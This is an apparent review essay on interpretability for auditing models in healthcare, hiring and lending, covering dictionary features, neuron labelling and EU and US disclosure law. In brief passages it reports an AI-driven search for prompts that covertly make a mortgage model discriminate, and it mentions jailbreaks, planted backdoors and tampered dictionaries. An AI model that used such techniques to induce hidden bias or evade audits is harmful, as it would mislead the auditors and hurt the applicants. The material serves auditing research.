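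The researchers measured the bias by comparing outputs, so that method alone would have found it in all five comparisons. The dictionary helped them choose what to test. They picked cocaine, high blood pressure in pregnancy and fibroids because the feature responded to them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are useful for this purpose in fairness audits, where they could reveal biasing concepts that nobody had thought to check. The healthcare study is only a partial example, because earlier researchers had already found from outputs alone that models change clinical predictions with a patient's race.

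### Emergencies the model missed

A medical model can also fail patients of every group. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards. But a probe trained on its activations scored 0.98 at distinguishing hazardous from harmless cases, where guessing scores 0.5.

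The researchers trained a dictionary and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then clamped the top 20 to their average strength in the cases the model got right, but none of the model's answers changed. They think later layers compensated for the edit.

However, the dictionary was poor. The researchers trained it on activations from just these 400 cases, and about 1,455 features were active on each token, at least ten times the usual number. The complete lack of change is also suspicious, because pushing the activations in a random direction at another layer changed 14 answers. Steering along the average difference between detected and missed hazards worked better. At its strongest setting, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections.

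The gap between what the model's activations contain and what its answers contain is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers searched the answers for keywords, and a better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. Part of the probe's success may also come from recognising the source of the text rather than the hazard. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would score about 0.83.

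Doctors' labels are enough to count a model's misses in a test. During real use, when no doctor has labelled the case yet, a probe could add a warning. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag cases for human review. Someone would first have to show that the probe works on real messages, and only 12 of the real messages in the study contained a hazard.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Removing demographic information from a medical model can also remove information about disease. Glaucoma, for example, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the appearance of the optic disc. If a model detects glaucoma less accurately after an auditor removes age from its activations, the model may have been using age as a shortcut and flagging older-looking eyes. Alternatively, the visual signs of ageing and glaucoma may overlap, so the auditor also removed some of the information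 needed to detect glaucoma.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a way to tell these apart:

1. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
2. Retrain a simple disease classifier on the activations for these pairs.
3. Remove the directions for age and sex, retrain again and measure the loss of accuracy.
4. Subtract the loss caused by removing directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

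Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within the pairs, so removing a shortcut should not make the model's predictions worse, but removing an overlap still should.

Sharma tried this on six models, three for photographs of the retina and three for chest X-rays. Before Sharma matched patients, removing age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest loss was 0.09, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It came from a glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients were younger than the sick ones, and it disappeared after matching by age. In four other combinations, a small loss remained after matching by age but disappeared after matching by sex as well, so an auditor who controlled only for age would have mistaken reliance on sex for reliance on biology.

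Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses, because no overlap exceeded the test's resolution of 0.005. That conclusion is weakest for the glaucoma dataset with the largest loss, which yielded only 79 pairs. The experiments that measured the resolution used larger datasets.

The directions in this study came from patients with known ages and sexes, not from a dictionary. Sharma also uses the model's scores alone to check whether healthy older patients receive higher disease scores than healthy younger ones. By this measure, further training on the small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled the model's dependence on age, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Comparing outputs can therefore reveal the problem, but healthy older eyes might also score higher because ageing looks like glaucoma. The test on activations helps to distinguish that explanation from the model using age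 as a shortcut, which a developer needs to do before deciding whether to remove age.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling models not to discriminate made them treat job candidates almost equally only when the prompts were unrealistically simple. Earlier studies had used such prompts and had suggested that bias was easy to fix. Karvonen and Marks gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

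The gaps in interview rates were close to zero when the prompt contained little else. They grew when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

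The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of these cases.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender without using a dictionary, by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's over labelled examples. At every layer and token, they then clamped the activation's strength along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This requires access to activations, so they could do it only with open models.

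The gaps fell to under 1 point in most settings and were under 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from examples that stated race or signalled it through names, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the strength to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

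This is the best result so far for repairing a fault of this kind through activations, and it contrasts with the healthcare study. Several differences in method might explain the contrast. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, and their directions could capture information that a dictionary spreads over many features or leaves in its reconstruction error. But the bias was discovered by comparing outputs on sufficiently realistic prompts, not by the internal method.

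Such comparisons can detect very small differences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 models, each tested on over 24,000 paired job postings. OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable racial gap in 2026. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the 2026 models could still show a gap under different prompts.

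### Equal decisions, unequal activations

Two studies from 2026 report that models' activations differed between groups even where their decisions did not. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by a novice. Steering along this direction changed hiring decisions. For Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of candidates accepted for an IT job from 50% to 75%, and steering the other way lowered it to 25%. Without steering, hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender, but the strength of the expertise direction did.

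Comparing outputs would have missed this difference, though it isn't clear how much it matters. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so a higher score doesn't always mean an advantage.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studies mortgage decisions by Gemma 3 12B. The model was given 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one.

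The researchers added a multiple of this difference at a middle layer to push approved applications with white-associated names towards the average for Black-associated names. This turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had much less effect. Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse asymmetry.

Changing nearly all the decisions, however, took a push of 40 times the average difference between the groups. That difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so the push was about 40% of that size, far more than changing a name would ever produce. As a control, the researchers used differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect, but those differences were also smaller, so the same multiple gave a weaker push.

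Changing the prompt gave better evidence that the signal matters. An AI system searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without openly asking for discrimination. In the most successful of four runs, the model approved 38% of new applications with white-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names. In the least successful, the gap was 2 percentage points. A small amount of further training could also make the model discriminate. The internal difference gave the researchers a reason to run the search, but the search used only the model's decisions, so an auditor without access to activations could have run it too.

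Tripathy and Buckmann searched Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at four layers for features that differed between the groups, but none of the features they found had to do with race. They suggest that information about race is spread across many features, or that dictionaries with 16,000 features are too small. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found information about race and ethnicity distributed across the internals of three other models, which supports the first explanation.

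An internal difference of this kind is therefore a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that the model discriminates. Such differences would be more useful to auditors if models with larger ones were known to be more likely to become biased in realistic conditions. Auditors could test this by measuring the differences in many models under simple prompts, then checking which models become biased when the prompts include the kind of details that Karvonen and Marks used.

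### Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. No trial appears to have tested this with doctors, recruiters or lenders using explanations based on a model's internal features. The closest study is probably *DECODE* (2026), in which three people with experience in interpretability research used a tool to diagnose faulty feature labels. It uses case studies rather than a controlled trial because the field is so new.

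Trials of other kinds of explanation give reasons for doubt. Many of them used highlights that mark the parts of an image behind a prediction:

- In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased predictions with explanations. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.
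- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and highlights. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, notes that the last improvement wasn't statistically significant.
- Radiologists did better in one study when explanations pointed to features of the image in front of them than when they saw typical examples, as *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports.

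An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who answered questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34% when none did. But physicians who had been right rejected wrong advice only 35% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92% when none did. The supported and unsupported answers concerned different questions, so the citations may not fully explain these differences. If they do, citations would help overall only where the model gives correct advice to physicians who are wrong at least 1.3 times as often as it gives wrong advice to physicians who are right.

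Human review is not a reliable safeguard in hiring either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using a simulated AI that favored some races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

Feature-based explanations might do better because they could identify the wrong assumption. "The model relied on the patient's age" is easier to dispute than a coloured patch on a scan. But they might do worse if their apparent precision makes a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. Barez's proposed test could settle this. Experts would review predictions that include known errors, and the test would compare feature-based explanations with image highlights, the model's own written reasoning, and no explanation. It would also measure how often experts reject correct predictions,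 because an explanation that led doctors to reject every prediction would also lead them to catch every error.

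## Does a feature mean what its label says?

An explanation such as "the model relied on the patient's age" helps a doctor only if the feature behind it represents age. The label might be wrong, or no label might be right because the dictionary has divided the activations in a way that matches nothing the network uses. Auditors can test a label fairly well, but testing a dictionary is much harder. In late 2026 several researchers argued that auditors could avoid dictionaries by labelling the network's own neurons.

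### How a dictionary can mislead

A dictionary can leave out something important. Suppose an activation is 3 along a direction for heart disease and 1 along a perpendicular direction for lack of insurance, and the dictionary has an entry only for heart disease. The reconstruction error has a squared length of 1 out of 10, so the dictionary captures 90% of the activation's squared length but misses insurance entirely. If the insurance direction determines whether the model recommends an expensive scan, the auditor will search for the cause among features that have nothing to do with it. Gaps of this size are normal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B that reproduced 85% of the variance with about 160 features active per token.

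The features an auditor singles out may capture much less than the whole dictionary does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a dictionary on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights, using the task of identifying which of two people a sentence was about. The full dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance, but the 15 features that clearly tracked people's names explained only 31%.

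A dictionary can also split one concept across several features. It might have separate features for food, drug and pollen allergies but none for allergy in general. An auditor who ablates the drug allergy feature leaves the other two in place. Splitting also makes a concept look less important than it is. If allergies appear in 9% of patient records and each of the three features covers a third of those, a list ranked by how often features are active will show three features at 3% instead of one at 9%. Splitting may explain why Ahsan and Wallace found several race-related features in each model they studied.

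Sometimes a general feature exists but is inactive wherever a more specific one takes over. Let g be a direction for pregnancy, and let s, at right angles to it, be whatever distinguishes pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Both have length 1, and the record of a patient with pre-eclampsia gives the activation g + s. Two different dictionaries can both represent it exactly:

| Dictionary entries | Code for g + s | Sparsity penalty |
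|---|---|---|
| g and s | (1, 1) | 2λ |
| g and (g + s)/√2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41λ |

Training favours the lower penalty, so the pregnancy feature is active for pregnant patients in general but not for those with pre-eclampsia. Its label looks correct because all the texts that activate it are about pregnancy, but a monitor that relied on it would miss some of the patients at greatest risk.

A feature can miss inputs that fit its label because a more specific feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. In 2025, Chanin and colleagues described a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", because a feature for that word had taken over. They found absorption across hundreds of dictionaries, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

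Finally, the list of features depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. One might sort medical notes by disease, for example, and another by the organ affected. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and different seeds, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. The unmatched features may still be useful, but an auditor can't treat either dictionary as an inventory of what the network contains. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of dictionaries, along with splitting, absorption and duplicated features.

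All these problems can arise by accident, but someone can also tamper with a dictionary deliberately, so an auditor has to check where it came from.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

If dictionaries find a network's real features, they should score much better than dictionaries whose features are largely random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this, starting with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each 100-number activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The researchers trained four kinds of dictionary and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

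When every direction was equally common, three of the four kinds explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them recovered only 3. The fourth kind, which keeps exactly the k strongest entries for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

The researchers then made some directions far rarer than others, as some are in real networks. The most common was active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four dictionaries now explained about 71% of the variance. The exact-k dictionary recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Dictionaries therefore tend to miss rare directions, which makes it harder to use them to find a rare fault. The percentages may not carry over to a language model, because the artificial directions were independent of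 one another and real features are not.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped versions. In one, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, the feature directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points remained at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.) This last version did almost as well as ordinary training:

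| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels on unseen text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes on selected features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from a test in which researchers swap feature values to make the model say that Paris is in Japan. The model should still say that people in Paris speak French.

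However, these directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so a truly random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given concept. The handicapped dictionary therefore had plenty of room to learn. Training evidently does find something, since the versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse, explaining only about 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts.

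More worryingly, roughly 30% of the features had labels that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy even when the encoder's weights were random. A random direction will be strongly active on some texts, and those texts may well have something in common that a language model can usually name. A good label score therefore shows that the label describes when a feature is active, but not that the network uses the feature.

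Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary should show that it clearly beats the random versions. An auditor could ask for the same comparison before relying on a dictionary's labels. Each dictionary in the study took about 12 hours to train on a single chip, so the comparison takes little compute for a small model.

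### Testing a label on text

A label's score on the prediction test described earlier depends heavily on which texts are chosen where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active only on text about diabetes, but its label is "medical text", and the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts. If the inactive texts are random and 2% of them are medical, only the predictions for that 2% are wrong, and accuracy is 99%. If the inactive texts are all about other diseases, the predictions for all of them are wrong, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

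The label "medical text" is also much too broad, which the 99% doesn't reflect. If one text in 1,000 is about diabetes and 20 in 1,000 are medical, the feature is active in only one in 20 medical texts. An auditor should therefore test the feature on near misses, which are texts that closely fit the label but lack some detail that might matter. For a feature labelled "dosage errors", near misses would include correct dosages, mistakes in a diagnosis, and a pharmacist's advice on avoiding dosage errors.

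Near misses test whether a label is too broad. To find out whether it is too narrow, the auditor has to look at texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label, including those that activate it only weakly. To test for absorption, the auditor lists specific cases of the concept, such as every complication of pregnancy, and checks that the feature is active on each.

How well a label holds up also depends on the kind of text used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short critique of recent work on neurons, argues that explanations should be tested on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, the developer's standing instructions, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour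 better than just reading the prompt does. A label that works on encyclopedia articles but fails on jailbreaks would be of little use to someone auditing safeguards.

### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

An auditor can read part of what a feature does from the weights. A model scores each possible next word t by taking the dot product of its final activation with a fixed list of numbers for that word, uₜ. Apart from a normalisation step, a feature with direction d therefore changes the score of word t by an amount proportional to

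d·uₜ

An auditor can calculate this for every word in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. The auditor can also find which input words tend to activate the feature, using a similar calculation with the encoder's weights and the list of numbers that represents each word when it enters the model.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied both calculations to published dictionaries. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes forms of "trust" and "distrust". They classed a feature as having a clear meaning if its ten most promoted words had similar spellings, the model represented those words similarly, and the effect was concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on their cutoffs, but Llama-3-70B judged the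 features without seeing the classification, and its judgments agreed well with theirs.

They also checked the calculation by ablation. In almost every comparison, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top word more than removing a similarly strong feature that had failed. The typical changes were 0.8–7.1 for features that had passed and 0.02–0.13 for those that had failed. These scores are logarithmic, so a change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a word's odds.

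Checking the words a feature promotes can expose a wrong label, but it is only one check among several. In Anthropic's steering experiment, for example, the promoted words did not distinguish the two features for green. The method also works poorly in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the promoted words give a clear meaning for almost no early features, compared with more than half of those in the last layer. For early layers, an auditor has to look at the words that activate a feature instead.

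The features that fail may still be meaningful. Some may change which earlier words the next attention block draws on, and a list of promoted words would not show this effect.

A network's weights can also include strong connections that have no effect in practice, because the components they link are never active together on ordinary text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these connections, which can arise because many components have to communicate through the same limited space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. An auditor who finds a strong connection from a feature for ethnicity to one for refusing a loan should therefore check whether any realistic loan application activates both.

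### Intervening on a feature

The most direct way to test what a feature does is to change it and see what happens. Munigety makes this the third of five steps. The auditor writes down what would count as success, extracts candidate features, intervenes on them, repeats the tests on altered inputs, and measures how often the result is wrong when it is used alongside other safeguards. Writing down the criteria first matters because a dictionary contains thousands of features, and some will fit almost any explanation proposed afterwards.

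The demonstration used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Some dictionary features responded very selectively to one name, and on selectivity alone they looked like the mechanism for choosing the answer. Ablating one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. At the average preference of 3.73, that reduction would halve the odds, from about 42:1 to 21:1, without changing the answer. Even when Munigety ablated 15 of these features at once, the model chose correctly on 98% of the prompts.

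The features were therefore real causes, but not necessary ones. More selective features also tended to have less effect when ablated (correlation −0.56). This evidence comes from a few features in one small model, but it is a useful warning because auditors naturally pick the most selective features to investigate.

When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the features kept responding to much the same things, but ablating them had much less effect. A monitor might still work after such a change, because it only requires the feature to be active at the right times. But an edit works only if the feature influences the answer, so it could fail on a rephrased prompt even though the feature is still active and its label is still correct.

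Munigety also estimated what a monitor built from these features would be worth to a company that uses a model to draft customer replies. Without a monitor, an error rate of 2% at $50 per missed error costs $1,000 per 1,000 replies. The best monitor reduced this to $8.96, including $0.42 for each false alarm, which requires catching at least 99% of the errors. All the costs are assumptions, and few real faults are as easy to recognise as the wrong name in a sentence with a fixed pattern.

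The effect of an intervention can also depend on its strength and on what it is combined with. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. No single label could be right for that direction. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt created these directions on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that dictionary features behave this way. But because a network can respond to a direction in ways that no simple label captures, an auditor should test a label at several strengths and in combination with other features.

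### The case for neurons

An auditor who could read neurons directly would not need a dictionary. Researchers mostly gave up on reading neurons because they looked like a jumble. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a tiny language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now believes researchers misread much of the early evidence.

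One example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image network InceptionV1 in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Another example is the network's last layer, where almost no neurons made sense. When Cammarata trained the network with later improvements in network design, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car instead of one for each, but they didn't pack unrelated things together either.

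For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. These treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because the two can have different roles. Roughly 90% of these neuron halves had one main role, 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single idea. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

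Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. Someone who hadn't watched that neuron develop might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated. Cammarata would reply that the reason they share a neuron matters more than the count, which is fair if the aim is to understand the network. But an auditor who sees the neuron active on a new text still has to work out which meaning applies.

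Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire tested neurons more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy which passages would activate them, though the comparison was with random text rather than similar passages that don't activate the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

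In the first of two posts Anthropic published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed list of numbers, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still do one thing, as the "John" neuron described earlier does.

Shone and Dunlap answer three objections to neurons:

- To the objection that one neuron mixes unrelated concepts, they reply with the figure given earlier, that a neuron contributes two at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.
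- Others had suggested that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- Facts do seem to be spread over many neurons, since it usually takes changes to many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an auditor can still read them.

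The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time, so a neuron could contribute one concept in medical text and another in legal text without affecting the figure.

In the second post, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on practical tasks. Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, but steering with the neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. That is a good result for a method that needs no labelled examples, and dictionary features chosen by their default labels have often done worse.

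Researchers compared fine-tuned models with the originals to study backdoors, emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. This helped them find the neurons behind the planted behaviour, and they built methods to search for that behaviour using the weights alone. The same approach helped show how unlearning can hide knowledge.

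### What the sceptics dispute

The most detailed reply comes from inneratom-ai, who points out that Goodfire's figures on sparsity all come from one model. The reply measures how many neurons each of 23 models must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. The share that a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises:

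| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The largest Gemma model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. A typical dictionary has between 32 and 150 active features. This comparison favors dictionaries, because putting their reconstructions into every layer would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. Still, no person could read 286,000 labels for every word of an answer.

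The growing number of neurons is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain everything a model does. It is a smaller problem for an auditor who wants to trace one fault or find out why the model rejected a loan application, because most of the neurons will be irrelevant. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that a circuit built from neurons can be both small and accurate.

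inneratom-ai also questions whether Goodfire's model is typical. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Whether this also happens in the model that Goodfire tested is still unknown. A planned study will test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, which matters more to auditors than the number of neurons does.

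In August 2026, Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still described neurons as contributing to several features of a computation, depending on the context. This is consistent with the 1% figure, but it means one fixed label per neuron may not be enough.

Neurons also cover only part of the network, because attention blocks have no equivalent. Linsefors still expects features to overlap in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons and so must compress information much more. If she is right, auditors could read neurons directly but would still need a dictionary, a probe or something similar to read the information that attention moves between words.

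### What auditors would gain

Where neurons are good enough, an auditor doesn't have to train a dictionary or accept its reconstruction error. Neurons also don't depend on a second model's random seed, and nobody can tamper with them without changing the network itself. Each neuron keeps its position when a developer fine-tunes the model. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had, so labels written for a popular open model might remain useful for the versions that hospitals and banks adapt from it.

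Other problems would remain. A concept can be spread over many neurons, just as it can be split across dictionary features, and a neuron for a general concept may not activate on some specific case of it. Neurons also need labels, and an automatic description can miss what a neuron does, as it did for the "John" neuron. Neuron labels therefore need the same tests as dictionary feature labels, using near misses, the weights and interventions.

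## Would two auditors agree, and would a regulator accept the result?

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and an auditor reports that the model doesn't rely on an applicant's age. A second auditor with the same model and tools might pick a different dictionary, ablate features differently or test the model on different applications. If the two reports contradict each other, a regulator has no good reason to accept either. This could happen even if both auditors had all the access they wanted, so closing the audit gap wouldn't prevent such disagreements. No law yet specifies how auditors should make these choices, and the most direct measurement of their effect is discouraging.

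### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second covers safety-related AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and from 2 August 2028 for the second.

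Four parts of the Act bear on internal evidence:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can "correctly interpret" its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Annex IV lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain. This includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", its accuracy for specific groups, and the technical measures that help users interpret its output.
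- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The bank or employer that made the decision owes the explanation, even if only the developer can read the model's activations.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may already apply. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear what effect the right has before December 2027.

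None of these provisions mentions features, circuits or activations. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be and provides no method for checking it. Saliency maps could satisfy the wording despite their poor record. A developer could probably also describe a model's "general logic" by giving its architecture, training objective and main inputs.

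The Act doesn't exclude feature-level evidence either. Developers that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Those that don't must describe in detail what they did instead, and that description could include a feature audit. Outside experts would seldom check it before release, though. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring model assesses its own product.

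The European Union also exempts most systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This could discourage repairs, because a developer that edits a fault out of an older hiring model might lose the exemption if a regulator counts the edit as a significant change.

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for denying credit. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, lenders can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. They must name the factor, such as "length of residence", but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

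The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, withdrew two circulars about these notices in May 2025. One concerned decisions based on complex algorithms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains in force, and the CFPB's official interpretation still includes it.

Other parts of Regulation B changed in July 2026. The new version eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results alone, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Evidence about what a model bases its decisions on may therefore matter more in credit cases, but the rule doesn't require that evidence to come from inside the model.

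A lender could easily put a feature's label in a denial notice, since both just name a factor. But the lender would still need evidence that the feature was a principal reason for the decision, and two auditors could rank the features differently.

### The flip rate

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, proposes a way to measure such disagreement. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different analyses of the same model lead to different statements about it. If there are N analyses, of which n₁ give the first statement, n₂ the second and so on, the flip rate is

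F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ N(N − 1)

For example, suppose ten auditors study where in a model a behaviour arises. Four attribute it to the early layers, three to the middle layers and three to the late layers. Ten auditors form 45 pairs. The group of four contains 6 pairs and the two groups of three contain 3 each, so 12 pairs agree. The other 33 disagree, so the flip rate is 33 ÷ 45, or 73%.

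Mahale also proposes a threshold for filing evidence with a regulator. A developer could file a statement only if at least 1 − α of the analyses produce the same result, where α is the tolerance. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. In the example, the most common result appears in 40% of the analyses, so it fails at all three.

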